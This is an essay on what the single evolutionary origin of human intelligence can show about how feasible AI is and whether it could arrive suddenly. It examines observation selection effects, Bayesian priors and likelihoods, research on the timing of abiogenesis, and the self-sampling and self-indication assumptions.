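# What the evolution of human intelligence can show about AI: observation selection effects and the single-case problem

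## What human origins are asked to prove about AI

Human-level intelligence is known to have arisen only once, on Earth, by natural selection. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used that event as evidence since at least the 1970s, and they draw two conclusions from it. The first is that engineers ought to be able to produce something comparable, because they can plan ahead and an unguided process produced human intelligence. The second is that AI might advance suddenly after a long stretch of modest progress, because humans pulled far ahead of the other apes within a few million years.

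Both inferences face the same two problems. The first is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because evidence can be collected only where there is an observer. People can ask where human intelligence came from only because it arose, so they would find that it had arisen however improbable that was. The second is the *single-case problem*, which is that one observed instance is a poor basis for inferring a probability, a rate or a typical pattern. An alien biologist who had picked Earth at random would avoid the selection effect but would still face the single-case problem.

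### From evolution to engineering

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1978) gave an early version of the feasibility argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. He argued that biological evolution and human technology work in much the same way. Both try many possibilities, keep the best and combine partial successes, and both have limited time and materials. A device found in nature should therefore not be impossibly hard to design. Moravec compared intelligence with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

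Flight is only loosely comparable to human-level intelligence. It evolved separately in insects, birds and bats, and none of those lineages led to humans. People could therefore have existed and noticed if flight had never evolved, whereas nobody could have noticed the absence of human-level intelligence. Moravec wrote of "several examples of intelligence", including octopuses, crows, dolphins and elephants as well as humans, but he granted that no other species had developed a technological culture. His other examples are evidence about the abilities those animals have, not about everything needed to reach human intelligence.

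In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution produced it, then humans can produce AI before long. By "AI" he meant a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and by "before long" he meant within centuries, barring disasters or a decision not to build it. This was much more cautious than Moravec's view in 1978 that human equivalence might come in the next decade. Moravec based his date on estimates of computer speed, not on the evolutionary argument, which supplies no date on its own.

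Chalmers recognized that someone could accept that evolution produced intelligence and still deny that engineers can, by arguing that evolution needed "an enormous amount of luck". He therefore reworded the first premise to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Anyone who believed in extraordinary luck would then have to reject that premise, which he thought remained plausible. But a mechanical process can still succeed only once in a vast number of tries. People usually dismiss such luck because it is improbable, but an observation selection effect removes that reason for dismissing it.

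Carl Shulman, an AI forecaster, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made this objection in detail. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, split the feasibility argument into two versions so that each premise could be examined separately. What they call the argument from problem difficulty runs as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes to produce.
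3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably build it before too long.

Premise 3 relies on an assumption about engineers, which Shulman defended in an undated talk, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, by treating evolution's record as an upper bound on difficulty. Natural selection explores small changes to what already exists, while people have theory and foresight. Some things that evolution hardly ever manages, such as fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, came fairly easily to industrial civilisation. Shulman allowed that this advantage may differ from one problem to the next. Shulman and Bostrom add that optimism about engineers has to come from outside the argument, and that too much of it makes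 the argument pointless, because if engineers can be expected to solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution, it doesn't matter how hard intelligence was for evolution.

Their other version, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, makes no general claim about how clever engineers are. It keeps premises 1 and 2 and adds that computers will before long be fast enough to repeat the relevant work of natural selection. They would do so by running genetic algorithms, which are programs that generate many variants of a design, score them and breed the next generation from the best. Repeat the process, and the result should include systems with human-level intelligence. (By the rough estimate in the same paper, the computation was far out of reach in 2012 unless engineers could search much more efficiently than nature did.)

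Both versions depend on premise 2. If it is false, and intelligence evolved on Earth against enormous odds, then the success of a blind search does not show that intelligence was easy to find, and the argument from problem difficulty loses its basis. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is also undermined, because one simulated Earth would almost certainly fail to produce intelligence. Engineers would have to simulate the histories of a vast number of planets to get one success, and the computation required would grow in proportion.

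If premise 2 is false, one argument for the feasibility of AI fails, but this doesn't show that AI is infeasible, and any other arguments are unaffected. Chalmers took roughly this position in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to commentators. He accepted that we can't dismiss extraordinary luck as improbable in this particular case, and he gave the evolutionary argument a "secondary role" behind an argument from brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a working brain. The evolutionary argument is still used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted, lists it as a common argument for feasibility and also describes the selection effect.

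### From apes to a jump

The suddenness argument starts from a comparison between humans and chimpanzees. A recent version appears in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and the chief difference in gross anatomy is that the human brain is three or four times larger. Human ancestors acquired that larger brain gradually, yet a huge gap in ability opened up quickly by evolutionary standards. The page explains this as a threshold effect, as in a nuclear reactor, where a little more uranium can turn a reaction that dies out into one that runs away, even though the individual neutrons are no different. If a smooth increase in brains could cross such a threshold, a smooth increase in AI systems probably could too, and since nobody knows what the threshold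 was for humans, nobody can tell how near AI is to one. The page notes that the book's larger case about the danger of AI does not require a jump. Whether one lineage can support this kind of forecast is disputed.

### Hard and Non-hard Intelligence

Shulman and Bostrom compare two hypotheses to show how little we can infer from the bare fact that humans evolved. Under *Non-hard Intelligence*, simple algorithms for intelligence are plentiful, and a smooth path of small improvements leads from the most primitive nervous systems to human-level brains. Human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life. Under *Hard Intelligence*, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path exists. Human-level intelligence then takes extraordinary luck to evolve, and does so on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life.

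*Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) puts the number of planets in the observable universe at probably no more than $10^{24}$. If every one of them had life, the expected number of civilisations among them under Hard Intelligence would be $10^{24} \times 10^{-1000} = 10^{-976}$, which is effectively zero. Hard Intelligence is therefore easiest to picture in a universe so much larger than the observable part that intelligent life still evolves on some planet. Whichever hypothesis is true, every civilisation that looks into its past will find that evolution produced it.

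The gradual evolution of human intelligence does not help decide between the two hypotheses. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, noted that natural intelligence had evolved in small steps through a chain of viable organisms, and inferred that artificial intelligence could do the same. But every civilisation descends from an unbroken chain of viable organisms, since a break would have ended the line. The hypotheses differ in how many lineages on other planets began similarly but never evolved intelligence, which our own ancestry cannot show.

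The two hypotheses are extremes, and human-level intelligence might instead arise on one living planet in a thousand, or one in $10^{30}$. Evidence against Hard Intelligence is therefore not necessarily evidence that most living planets produce a civilisation. Each hypothesis also combines a claim about algorithms with a claim about frequency, and one claim can be true without the other. If intelligence were rare only because few planets escape meteor impacts for long enough, that rarity would not hinder someone designing software. Shulman and Bostrom think luck with geology or meteors is unlikely to correspond to a serious problem for AI designers. They are less sure about early neurons, which might involve a real design difficulty.

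### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Three terms from probability theory make the tie between the hypotheses exact. The *prior* is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before considering a piece of evidence. The *likelihood* is the probability that the hypothesis gives to that evidence: if the hypothesis were true, how much would one expect to see this? The *posterior* is the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence has been taken into account. For two rival hypotheses $A$ and $B$ and evidence $E$, Bayes' rule connects them:

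$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

The left side is the ratio of the posteriors, and the right side is the ratio of the priors times the ratio of the likelihoods. Evidence changes the relative probability of $A$ and $B$ only if it is more likely under one than under the other.

Shulman and Bostrom use echolocation, the sonar of bats and dolphins, as an example. Suppose someone thinks it equally probable that echolocation evolves on 100% or on 1% of the planets that have observers like humans. The prior odds are then 1 to 1. The probability of finding echolocation on Earth is 1 under the first hypothesis and 0.01 under the second. Since Earth does have it, the posterior odds are 100 to 1, which means a probability of about 99% that echolocation is common. This single observation is strong evidence because humans would have been here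 to make it whether or not echolocation had evolved.

Any civilisation that examines its own planet will find that human-level intelligence evolved there, which is not true of echolocation. The likelihood of this evidence is 1 under both Non-hard Intelligence and Hard Intelligence, so the posterior equals the prior. Someone who gave Hard Intelligence a 50% chance beforehand should still give it 50%. In his talk, Shulman imagines a naive engineer who sees that sonar and intelligence both evolved on Earth and supposes they are about equally difficult. The engineer's inference is sensible for sonar but suspect for intelligence. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* makes the same distinction, saying that only steps off the human ancestral line can be argued to be probable on a planet that has already got as far as Earth had.

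The result of the calculation for intelligence depends on how one words the evidence. "A civilisation finds that intelligence evolved on its planet" has a likelihood of 1 on both hypotheses, so it favours neither. "Intelligence evolved on this particular planet" has a likelihood of $10^{-1000}$ on Hard Intelligence and more than one half on the alternative, so it would nearly refute Hard Intelligence. The right wording depends on contested rules for reasoning from one's own existence.

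### Probability, waiting time and speed

People who argue from human origins often run together three questions that have separate answers:

- How probable was the transition to human-level intelligence? This asks on what share of comparable planets it would ever happen.
- How long was it awaited? The *waiting time* of an evolutionary step is the time from when the step becomes possible until it happens.
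- How fast did it go once it had begun?

A passenger can't tell from a ten-minute bus ride how long the next person will wait at the stop, or whether the bus runs at all on Sundays. Similarly, an improbable change in some animal's brain might take billions of years to occur on a planet, and its consequences might then unfold in a few million.

The feasibility argument depends on probability and the suddenness argument on speed. Waiting time matters mainly as a clue to probability, since a step that happens easily should tend to happen early. An answer about one of these quantities does not settle the others. Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor about six million years ago, which limits how long the change to human intelligence took but does not show that it is easy to reach from an ape. Learning anything from the dates about how many ape-like lineages, on Earth or elsewhere, would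 ever begin that change requires a model of waiting times.

A few dates recur in these arguments. The date for the human–chimpanzee split comes from *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025), which compared new, nearly complete genomes from six ape species. Several of the others are older or rougher estimates.

| Event | Approximate date | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
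| Formation of Earth | 4.54 billion years ago | Shulman and Bostrom |
| First life | By 3.8 billion years ago | Earliest fossils, as given by Shulman |
| Complex cells (cells with a nucleus) | At least 1.6 billion years ago | Common textbook figure, from fossils |
| Animals with nervous systems | Between 1 billion and 560 million years ago | Shulman and Bostrom |
| Human–chimpanzee split | 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago | Yoo and colleagues |
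| End of Earth's habitability | Somewhat over 1 billion years from now | Shulman and Bostrom |

The date for first life is among the least certain, because traces of life in such old rocks are hard to tell from the products of ordinary chemistry. The range of dates for nervous systems has a firmer lower end, because the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, already had a simple nervous system.

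The last row is a forecast that a brightening Sun will evaporate the oceans. Shulman and Bostrom treat a billion years as an upper bound on the time left, because some other event might make Earth uninhabitable sooner, especially for large mammals. Adding a billion years to Earth's age gives a *habitable window*, the period in which the planet can support life, of roughly 5.5 billion years. Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through it.

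## What one success can show about probability

Let $p$ be the chance that a planet with life evolves human-level intelligence. Nobody knows $p$ even to within several factors of ten, so a natural starting point is a *log-uniform prior*, which gives the same probability to every factor of ten. If $p$ lies between $10^{-20}$ and 1, the range contains twenty factors of ten, and each gets 5%. Values above 0.001 take up three of the twenty, so the prior probability that $p$ exceeds 0.001 is 15%.

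Now imagine that someone picked Earth at random from all the planets with life, went to look, and found intelligence there. The likelihood of that finding is $p$ itself. A log-uniform prior has a density proportional to $1/p$, and multiplying the two gives

$$\text{posterior density} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{p} \times p = 1.$$

The posterior is uniform, so $p$ is as likely to lie between 0.8 and 0.9 as between 0 and 0.1. A single observation has raised the probability that $p$ exceeds 0.001 from 15% to 99.9%.

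But nobody picked Earth at random. If the question could come up only where intelligence had evolved, and some such planet was bound to exist, then the likelihood is 1 whatever $p$ is, and the figure stays at 15%. Both calculations use the same fact about Earth and differ only in how the person reasoning from it came to learn it.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, get the same 99.9% for a related quantity, the chance that life arises at a suitable site. They derive it from a rule that counts one's own existence as evidence without correcting for selection, and they take the result as a reason to reject the rule. Someone who had spent their whole life in a windowless cell could use the rule to conclude that the Milky Way almost certainly has many planets with life.

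Their corrected likelihood also shows when intelligent life is "bound to exist" somewhere. If there are $N$ planets with life, the probability that at least one evolves intelligence is $1-(1-p)^N$, which is close to 1 when $p$ is much larger than $1/N$ and close to zero when $p$ is much smaller. Our existence is therefore evidence against values of $p$ so low that we would expect no intelligent life anywhere. With a million planets with life, this evidence removes most of the low end of the range and raises the probability that $p$ exceeds 0.001 from 15% to about 48%. With $10^{24}$ such planets, it removes nothing, and the probability stays at 15%.

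### The rule of succession

There is an old formula for predicting from a short record. Pierre-Simon Laplace's *rule of succession* gives the probability that the next trial will succeed, after $s$ successes in $n$ trials, as

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

One success in one trial gives 2/3. Applied to Earth, the rule would have intelligence evolving on about two living planets in three.

Laplace's formula comes from a uniform prior on $p$. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, points out that this prior is a strong claim, though it sounds like an admission of ignorance. It makes a probability between 0.49 and 0.51 exactly as plausible as one between 0 and 0.02, and it gives almost no weight to values as small as one in a million. Before any observation, it assigns 99.9% probability to values of $p$ above 0.001.

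The formula also assumes that a failure would have been recorded. If intelligence had not evolved on Earth, nobody would have been there to record the failure. The likelihood is then the same for every $p$, so the posterior stays uniform and the predicted chance falls from 2/3 to 1/2, the average of the prior.

A single observation can mislead even when it is drawn fairly. Brewer and colleagues imagine a woman, Alice, who has spent her whole life in a cell and knows that she was born in Wales but nothing else about the populations of countries. She starts with a uniform prior on Wales's share of the combined population of Wales and the United States. After updating on her birthplace, she assigns a probability of 3/4 to Wales having the larger population, although the United States has roughly a hundred times as many people. Alice reasoned correctly, but a sound method gives bad answers to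 a few of the people who use it, and they can't tell from a single observation that they are among those few.

### How much the prior decides

If the evidence doesn't change the prior, the posterior is the same as the prior, which depends on the arbitrary choice of $10^{-20}$ as the lowest possible value. If the range had gone down to $10^{-100}$, the top three orders of magnitude would have held 3% of the probability instead of 15%.

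In *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, the astronomer Brian Lacki (2016) looks for a less arbitrary prior for the chance that intelligence evolves at a suitable site, usually a rocky planet. He starts from a known argument that we are probably alone because a log-uniform prior has no natural lower limit, so most of its weight falls on values too small for even one other civilisation in the observable universe. Physics suggests a lower limit of around $10^{-10^{122}}$, since the observable universe has a finite number of possible states. A log-uniform prior over that range gives aliens in the observable universe a probability of about $10^{-122}$. No telescope detection could convince someone who held this prior, because fraud or hallucination would always be a likelier explanation.

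Lacki derives an alternative prior by counting the conditions that intelligence requires. Suppose there are $k$ independent conditions, each with a one-half chance of being met. The probability that all of them are met is about one in a thousand for ten conditions and about $10^{-30}$ for a hundred. People who are unsure of the order of magnitude of $k$ should spread their belief evenly over the logarithm of $k$, and so roughly evenly over the logarithm of the logarithm of the probability. This "log log" prior can allow for extremely small probabilities without being dominated by them.

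The table applies these priors to $p$. It gives the probability that $p$ exceeds 0.001 after the observation that intelligence evolved on Earth.

| Prior on $p$ | If Earth were a random living planet | If a success was certain to be seen |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 99.9999% | 99.9% |
| Log-uniform, down to $10^{-20}$ | 99.9% | 15% |
| Log-uniform, down to $10^{-100}$ | 99.9% | 3% |
| Log log, down to $10^{-20}$ | 99.98% | 54% |
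| Log log, down to $10^{-100}$ | 99.98% | 38% |

With a random planet, people who started far apart would end up agreeing. With a guaranteed success, they stay where they began.

Lacki's main estimate is an 18% probability that other intelligent life exists, or has existed, in the observable universe. It falls to 1.4% or rises to 47% depending on how he sets the lower limit and how many chances a planet gets. Our having evolved doesn't contribute to these figures, because Lacki assumes an effectively infinite universe, in which the likelihood of our existence is 1. The 18% should therefore be read as a careful description of ignorance rather than a measurement.

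### What a date adds

The details of a success can be informative even when the success itself is not. The best-studied case is *abiogenesis*, the origin of life from non-living matter. Any observer will find that life began on their planet, but not necessarily that it began early, as it seems to have done on Earth.

Lineweaver and Davis (2002), in *Does the Rapid Appearance of Life on Earth*, explain the reasoning with a daily lottery. Take a group of gamblers who have all won at least once within twelve days, and choose one at random. That the gambler has won tells you nothing about the odds, because everyone in the group has. But suppose the gambler reports a win within the first three days. If $q$ is the chance of winning on any one day, the probability of that report is

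$$\frac{1-(1-q)^3}{1-(1-q)^{12}}.$$

When $q$ is large, this is close to 1. When $q$ is tiny, a winner is about equally likely to have won on any of the twelve days, so it falls to about 3/12, or one quarter. An early win therefore favours an easy lottery over a very hard one, but by a factor of four at most.

For Earth, the first "day" began when giant impacts stopped sterilising the surface. Lineweaver and Davis estimated that life then took about 100 million years to appear, and at most about 600 million. They concluded, with 95% confidence, that life arises on more than 13% of Earth-like planets older than about a billion years.

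That conclusion depends very little on when life appeared. To allow for the time observers need to evolve, Lineweaver and Davis assumed only that life could have taken up to twice as long to appear, so the date can favour easy abiogenesis by a factor of two at most. They also put a uniform prior on the chance of life arising within the first period. Even without the date, that prior implies with 95% confidence that life arises on more than 9.75% of such planets. The early date raised this bound to about 13%.

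Brewer noticed the problem with the prior and redid the analysis in terms of $\mu$, the expected waiting time for life. Whether $\mu$ is 10 billion years or 10 trillion, given that life began before the present, it was equally likely to have begun at any time up to now. The likelihood is highest when $\mu$ is about equal to the time life actually took, and as $\mu$ grows it levels off without going to zero. With Brewer's figures of 250 million years for life to appear and 4.3 billion years until now, the peak is only about six times as high as the level part. If abiogenesis has happened once in the history of the universe, we were only a bit lucky with the date.

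Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, put the selection effect in more directly. If observers need billions of years to evolve, life had to begin by some deadline for them to be here now. Call the time until the first evidence of life $\Delta t_1$ and the time until the deadline $\Delta t_2$, both counted from when Earth became habitable. If abiogenesis is very fast, life is sure to appear within $\Delta t_1$. If it is very slow, the chance that it appeared that early, given that it met the deadline, is $\Delta t_1/\Delta t_2$. The evidence therefore favours fast over slow by about

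$$\frac{\Delta t_2}{\Delta t_1}.$$

This ratio of likelihoods is a *Bayes factor*, the number by which the evidence multiplies the prior odds. In Spiegel and Turner's optimistic case, life appeared within the first 200 million of 3 billion available years, which gives a factor of 15. In their conservative cases, life took up to 800 million of 900 million available years, which gives a factor of 1.1, or practically no evidence. They could get a factor of 300 only by supposing that life appeared within 10 million years, for which there is no direct evidence.

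They also tried three priors on the rate of abiogenesis. Life comes out as common under a prior uniform in the rate and rare under one uniform in the waiting time, and the fossils hardly change either prior. The date does affect the result under a log-uniform prior, but low rates remain possible, and they become more probable as the prior is extended to include lower rates.

### Better dates and longer odds

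Spiegel and Turner had to assume how long evolution takes to produce observers. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, instead estimates this together with the rate at which life arises. In his model, life arises at one constant rate, intelligence then arises at another, and both must happen within a habitable window of length $T$.

The central result needs only some geometry. Let $t$ be the time from the first oceans to the first evidence of life. The true origin came somewhere before that evidence, so the time from life to intelligence is uncertain by the same amount, $t$. If both processes are very slow, every pair of waiting times that fits inside the window is equally probable. Plotted against each other, those pairs fill a triangle of area $T^2/2$, and the pairs that match Earth's record fill a square of area $t^2$ inside it.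 The probability of Earth's record is then $2t^2/T^2$. If life is fast and only intelligence is slow, life starts at once and intelligence may arrive at any point in the window, so the probability is $t/T$. Dividing the second by the first gives

$$\frac{t/T}{2t^2/T^2} = \frac{T}{2t}.$$

(A slightly different formula applies when $t$ is large enough for the square to stick out of the triangle.) This factor is a minimum, because it is larger if intelligence evolves faster. Kipping puts the first oceans at 4.4 billion years ago and the end of the window 0.9 billion years from now, so $T$ is 5.3 billion years. Undisputed microfossils from Australia, just under 3.5 billion years old, give odds of 2.8 to 1 in favour of fast abiogenesis. Carbon in zircon crystals 4.1 billion years old, which may or may not come from living things, gives 8.7 to 1.

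Under the same model, the evolution of intelligence can't have been a fast process, since it took some 4 billion years. Beyond that, Kipping finds only very weak evidence that intelligence is rare, with odds of about 3 to 2 measured against an average over all possible rates.

Five years later the date for early life changed, because Moody and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that the *last universal common ancestor*, the organism or population from which all known life descends, lived about 4.2 billion years ago. No fossil of it exists, so the estimate comes from a molecular clock, which converts genetic differences between living organisms into time, using fossils and isotopes for calibration. *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025) describes this ancestor as an already complicated cell that had some defences against viruses and lived among other microbes, so life must have begun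 even earlier.

Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, puts the new date into the old formula. The gap between oceans and life shrinks to about 200 million years, and the odds rise to 13 to 1. He gets between 3 and 4 to 1 from 3.7-billion-year-old fossils in Greenland, and again about 9 to 1 from the zircon carbon. Statisticians conventionally call odds above 10 to 1 strong evidence, and 13 to 1 is the first result to pass that threshold. The odds stay above 11 to 1 whatever one assumes about how much longer Earth will be habitable.

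These figures are much more sensitive to the ancestor's date. Kipping's range, at about 68% confidence, is 9.9 to 18.4. The youngest date in the dating study's 95% interval is 4.09 billion years ago, for which the formula gives about 8.4. Kipping cautions that the date estimate is recent and may not hold up, and that conditions like Earth's may be rare even if life starts quickly wherever they occur.

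The 13 to 1 figure is a Bayes factor, not the probability that abiogenesis is fast, so it must be combined with a prior. A prior of 50% that abiogenesis is fast should rise to about 93%, and a prior of 1% to about 12%.

### The dispute over the likelihood

By 2026 the literature contained two different likelihood functions for what looked like the same evidence. Brewer's assumes that life began at some time before the present. Kipping's assumes that it began within the whole habitable window, including the part still to come. If $\lambda$ is the rate of abiogenesis and $t_a$ the time at which life began, the two, with Kipping's in simplified form, are

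$$L_{\text{Brewer}} = \frac{\lambda e^{-\lambda t_a}}{1-e^{-\lambda t_{\text{now}}}}, \qquad L_{\text{Kipping}} = \frac{\lambda e^{-\lambda t_a}}{1-e^{-\lambda T}}.$$

Brewer and colleagues show that both are correct. Starting from a rule called Full Indexical Conditioning, under which one conditions on existing and on being a random pick from everyone who exists, they derive a likelihood with three factors:

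$$\left(1-e^{-N\lambda T}\right) \times \frac{1-e^{-\lambda t_{\text{now}}}}{1-e^{-\lambda T}} \times \frac{\lambda e^{-\lambda t_a}}{1-e^{-\lambda t_{\text{now}}}}.$$

The first factor accounts for the fact that anyone exists on any of $N$ habitable planets, the second for our living at the present date, and the third for life having begun at $t_a$. The only mistake is to count the same fact twice or leave it out, so the right likelihood depends on what the prior already includes. Brewer's likelihood is the third factor alone, which is right if the prior already accounts for our existence and the present date. Kipping's is the second and third together, which is right if the prior does not yet account for the present date.

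Choosing between Brewer's likelihood and Kipping's changes the result by a factor of about two. If life took 0.5 billion years to begin, 4.5 billion years have passed until now, and the window is 10 billion years, the lifetime of the Sun, then the best-fitting rate is favored over an extremely low one by about 3.3 to 1 on Brewer's likelihood and about 7.4 to 1 on Kipping's. Both likelihoods level off at low rates. The new first factor goes to zero only at rates so low that life would be expected nowhere, so it excludes almost no rates if the number of habitable planets is very large.

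Brewer and colleagues therefore concluded in 2026 that the early date does not rule out the pessimistic possibilities. Their derivation assumes that the number of observers on a planet doesn't depend on when life began there, which they admit may be unrealistic. Their conclusion is compatible with Kipping's figure of 13 to 1. An early start is decent evidence that abiogenesis is fast, but the evidence would have to be many orders of magnitude stronger to overcome a prior heavily weighted towards life being rare.

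### Whether our existence is "old evidence"

Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, rejects the starting point of all these analyses. He thinks the fact that life exists on Earth is good evidence that abiogenesis is easy, and that those who set the likelihood of this fact to 1 have fallen into a trap known as the *problem of old evidence*. Facts we already know can support a hypothesis. Astronomers knew about the odd drift in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, and it still counted in favour of his theory. But if we give a fact a probability of 1 on every hypothesis because we already know it, it can't support any of them.

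Whitmire's remedy is to ask how probable the evidence was before it happened. A coin has come up heads three times. You know that it did, but the chance of three heads was 1/8 if the coin is fair and higher if it is loaded towards heads, so the result is evidence about the coin. In the same way, he says, one should ask how likely life was to begin on the lifeless Earth. The probability is about 1 if abiogenesis typically takes much less time than a planet stays habitable, and below 1/10 if it typically takes much more. With equal priors, the probability that abiogenesis is easy is then above 0.91.

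He is right about old evidence. Knowing a fact doesn't make its likelihood 1, and it would be a mistake to defend the selection effect only because one thought it did. The usual defence depends on how the case was selected. Suppose thousands of people each flip a coin three times, all with coins of the same make, and an interviewer speaks only to those who got three heads. Every interviewee will report three heads, whether the coins are fair or loaded. Reasoning from what was known before the flips doesn't help, because the interviewer chose whom to speak to after them. Observers who reason from the time when Earth was lifeless are in a similar position, since they picked it from all the lifeless planets because life later began there.

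Whitmire's analogy with human conception is better. Suppose couples have an 85% chance of conceiving in a year without contraception and a 1% chance with it, and that both kinds of couple are equally common. Given that you exist, the probability that your parents used no contraception is about 99%. This is correct because both kinds of couple exist in the same world and one kind has 85 times as many children. But the two hypotheses about abiogenesis describe different universes, one in which it is easy on every Earth-like planet and one in which it is hard on all of them. The matching question is whether human conception in general is easy or hard, and everyone alive would have been conceived in either case.

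Whitmire gives this version too, and again gets above 0.91. Accepting that answer requires favouring the easy world because more people exist in it. This is the Self-Indication Assumption, a contested rule about reasoning from one's own existence. Whitmire mentions the rule as extra support and calls it controversial, but his main argument seems to need it. The argument would also show far more than he claims, because his factor of 10 is only the minimum set by his definition of "hard". Against the hypothesis that life begins on one planet in $10^{100}$, the same reasoning would give a factor of about $10^{100}$, and one could conclude that the universe is full of life without making any astronomical observations.

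The objection is partly right, since our existence is evidence against any hypothesis on which nobody would exist, such as that an asteroid killed everything on Earth a million years ago. The factor $1-(1-p)^N$ already accounts for this. Whitmire grants in his conclusion that finding ourselves on a planet with life, on its own, shows only that the probability of abiogenesis isn't zero.

### A possibility and a working design

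Walker (2017), in *Origins of Life*, also concludes that one sample shows only that the probability of life is above zero; it could be anything up to and including 1. She writes that we could narrow this range either by finding a second sample of life with an independent origin or by understanding the mechanism well enough to calculate the probability from theory. Spiegel and Turner argue that finding even one neighbouring planet where life had started separately would be much stronger evidence than life's early start on Earth. We had to find ourselves on a planet with life, but our existence did not require life to start separately on a neighbouring one.

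Knowing that a probability is not zero tells us little about how often something happens, but it does establish that it is possible. Human intelligence exists and runs on about a kilogram of tissue and the energy in ordinary food, so the view that no physical system could do what people do is wrong. Selection effects distort estimates of frequency, but they don't change this conclusion, because it requires only one case.

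The human brain also gives researchers a working design to study. They can dissect it, record from it and measure how it learns, and their findings hold even if brains like ours evolve on only one living planet in $10^{30}$. That is why Chalmers could rely more on brain emulation than on evolution. One example can't show how many other designs would work, or how long it would take to find one by searching. Those numbers matter much more to someone who plans to rerun evolution on a computer than to someone who plans to copy the brain.

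## Rules for reasoning from the fact that we exist

Whether human existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist. Two rules dominate the literature. Someone who follows the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA) reasons as if they were randomly chosen from a group of observers, such as humans or intelligent beings, called their *reference class*. Someone who follows the *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA) also favours hypotheses, other things equal, in proportion to the number of observers in their situation that each one implies. People normally combine SIA with SSA, and "SIA" below means the two together.

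### God's Coin Toss

Shulman and Bostrom use a thought experiment to compare the rules. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, and if it lands tails, a thousand, each alone in a numbered room. You are one of these people and you know the set-up, but you haven't seen your room number. How probable is heads?

Under SSA the answer is 1/2, because everyone God created is in your position whichever way the coin fell. Now you learn that your room is one of the first ten. On heads this was certain. On tails only 10 people in 1,000 are in those rooms, so the likelihood is 1/100, and Bayes' rule gives

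$$\frac{P(\text{heads})}{P(\text{tails})} = \frac{1/2}{1/2} \times \frac{1}{1/100} = 100.$$

The probability of heads rises to 100/101, or about 99%.

Under SIA, you instead give tails a probability of 100/101 before you see your room number, because tails puts a hundred times as many people in your position. Seeing the number then multiplies the odds of heads by 100, as it did under SSA, which brings the probability of tails down to 1/2.

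Both rules have an awkward consequence. Suppose someone outside telephones room 3 and a person answers. Room 3 is occupied whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the caller has learned nothing about the coin and still gives heads a probability of 1/2. Once the caller mentions the room number, the occupant knows exactly what the caller knows. Under SIA, the occupant also gives heads 1/2. Under SSA, the occupant is 99% sure of heads, and sharing more information will not resolve the disagreement. The awkward consequence of SIA is that, before the call, the occupant is 99% sure that a fair coin landed tails.

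In *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, Barlow (2025) turned intuitions like these into two principles. People with the same information should agree, and your probability for a chance event should match its known chance. He added two milder principles, including that you should think yourself equally likely to be in any of the occupied rooms. He proved that no assignment of probabilities satisfies all four unless the number of observers, if there are any, is fixed in advance. SSA and SIA therefore each conflict with at least one plausible principle, and the dispute between them does not come from an arithmetic mistake.

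### Applying the rules to hard intelligence

In the evolutionary case, Hard Intelligence corresponds to heads and Non-hard Intelligence to tails, and we assume the universe is large enough to contain some intelligent life either way. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, SSA leaves the odds unchanged, because under both hypotheses every member of the class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved.

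SIA, by contrast, strongly favours Non-hard Intelligence. That hypothesis implies about $10^{1000}$ times as many planets with observers like us, so SIA multiplies the odds in its favour by $10^{1000}$. Biological evidence could not be strong enough to reverse this. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if everything else we know made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as Non-hard Intelligence, a follower of SIA should still happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard. Such a person could accept the premise that intelligence is non-hard for evolution without any fossil evidence.

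### What limits the SIA result

The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, but only up to a point. It counts only observers in our situation, and parts of that situation become rare if intelligence evolves very easily.

Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed. If intelligence reliably evolved within a few hundred million years, more planets would have intelligent life, but fewer would have acquired it as late as Earth did. Our late arrival therefore seems to favour an intermediate difficulty, at which evolving intelligence typically takes several billion years and succeeds fairly often.

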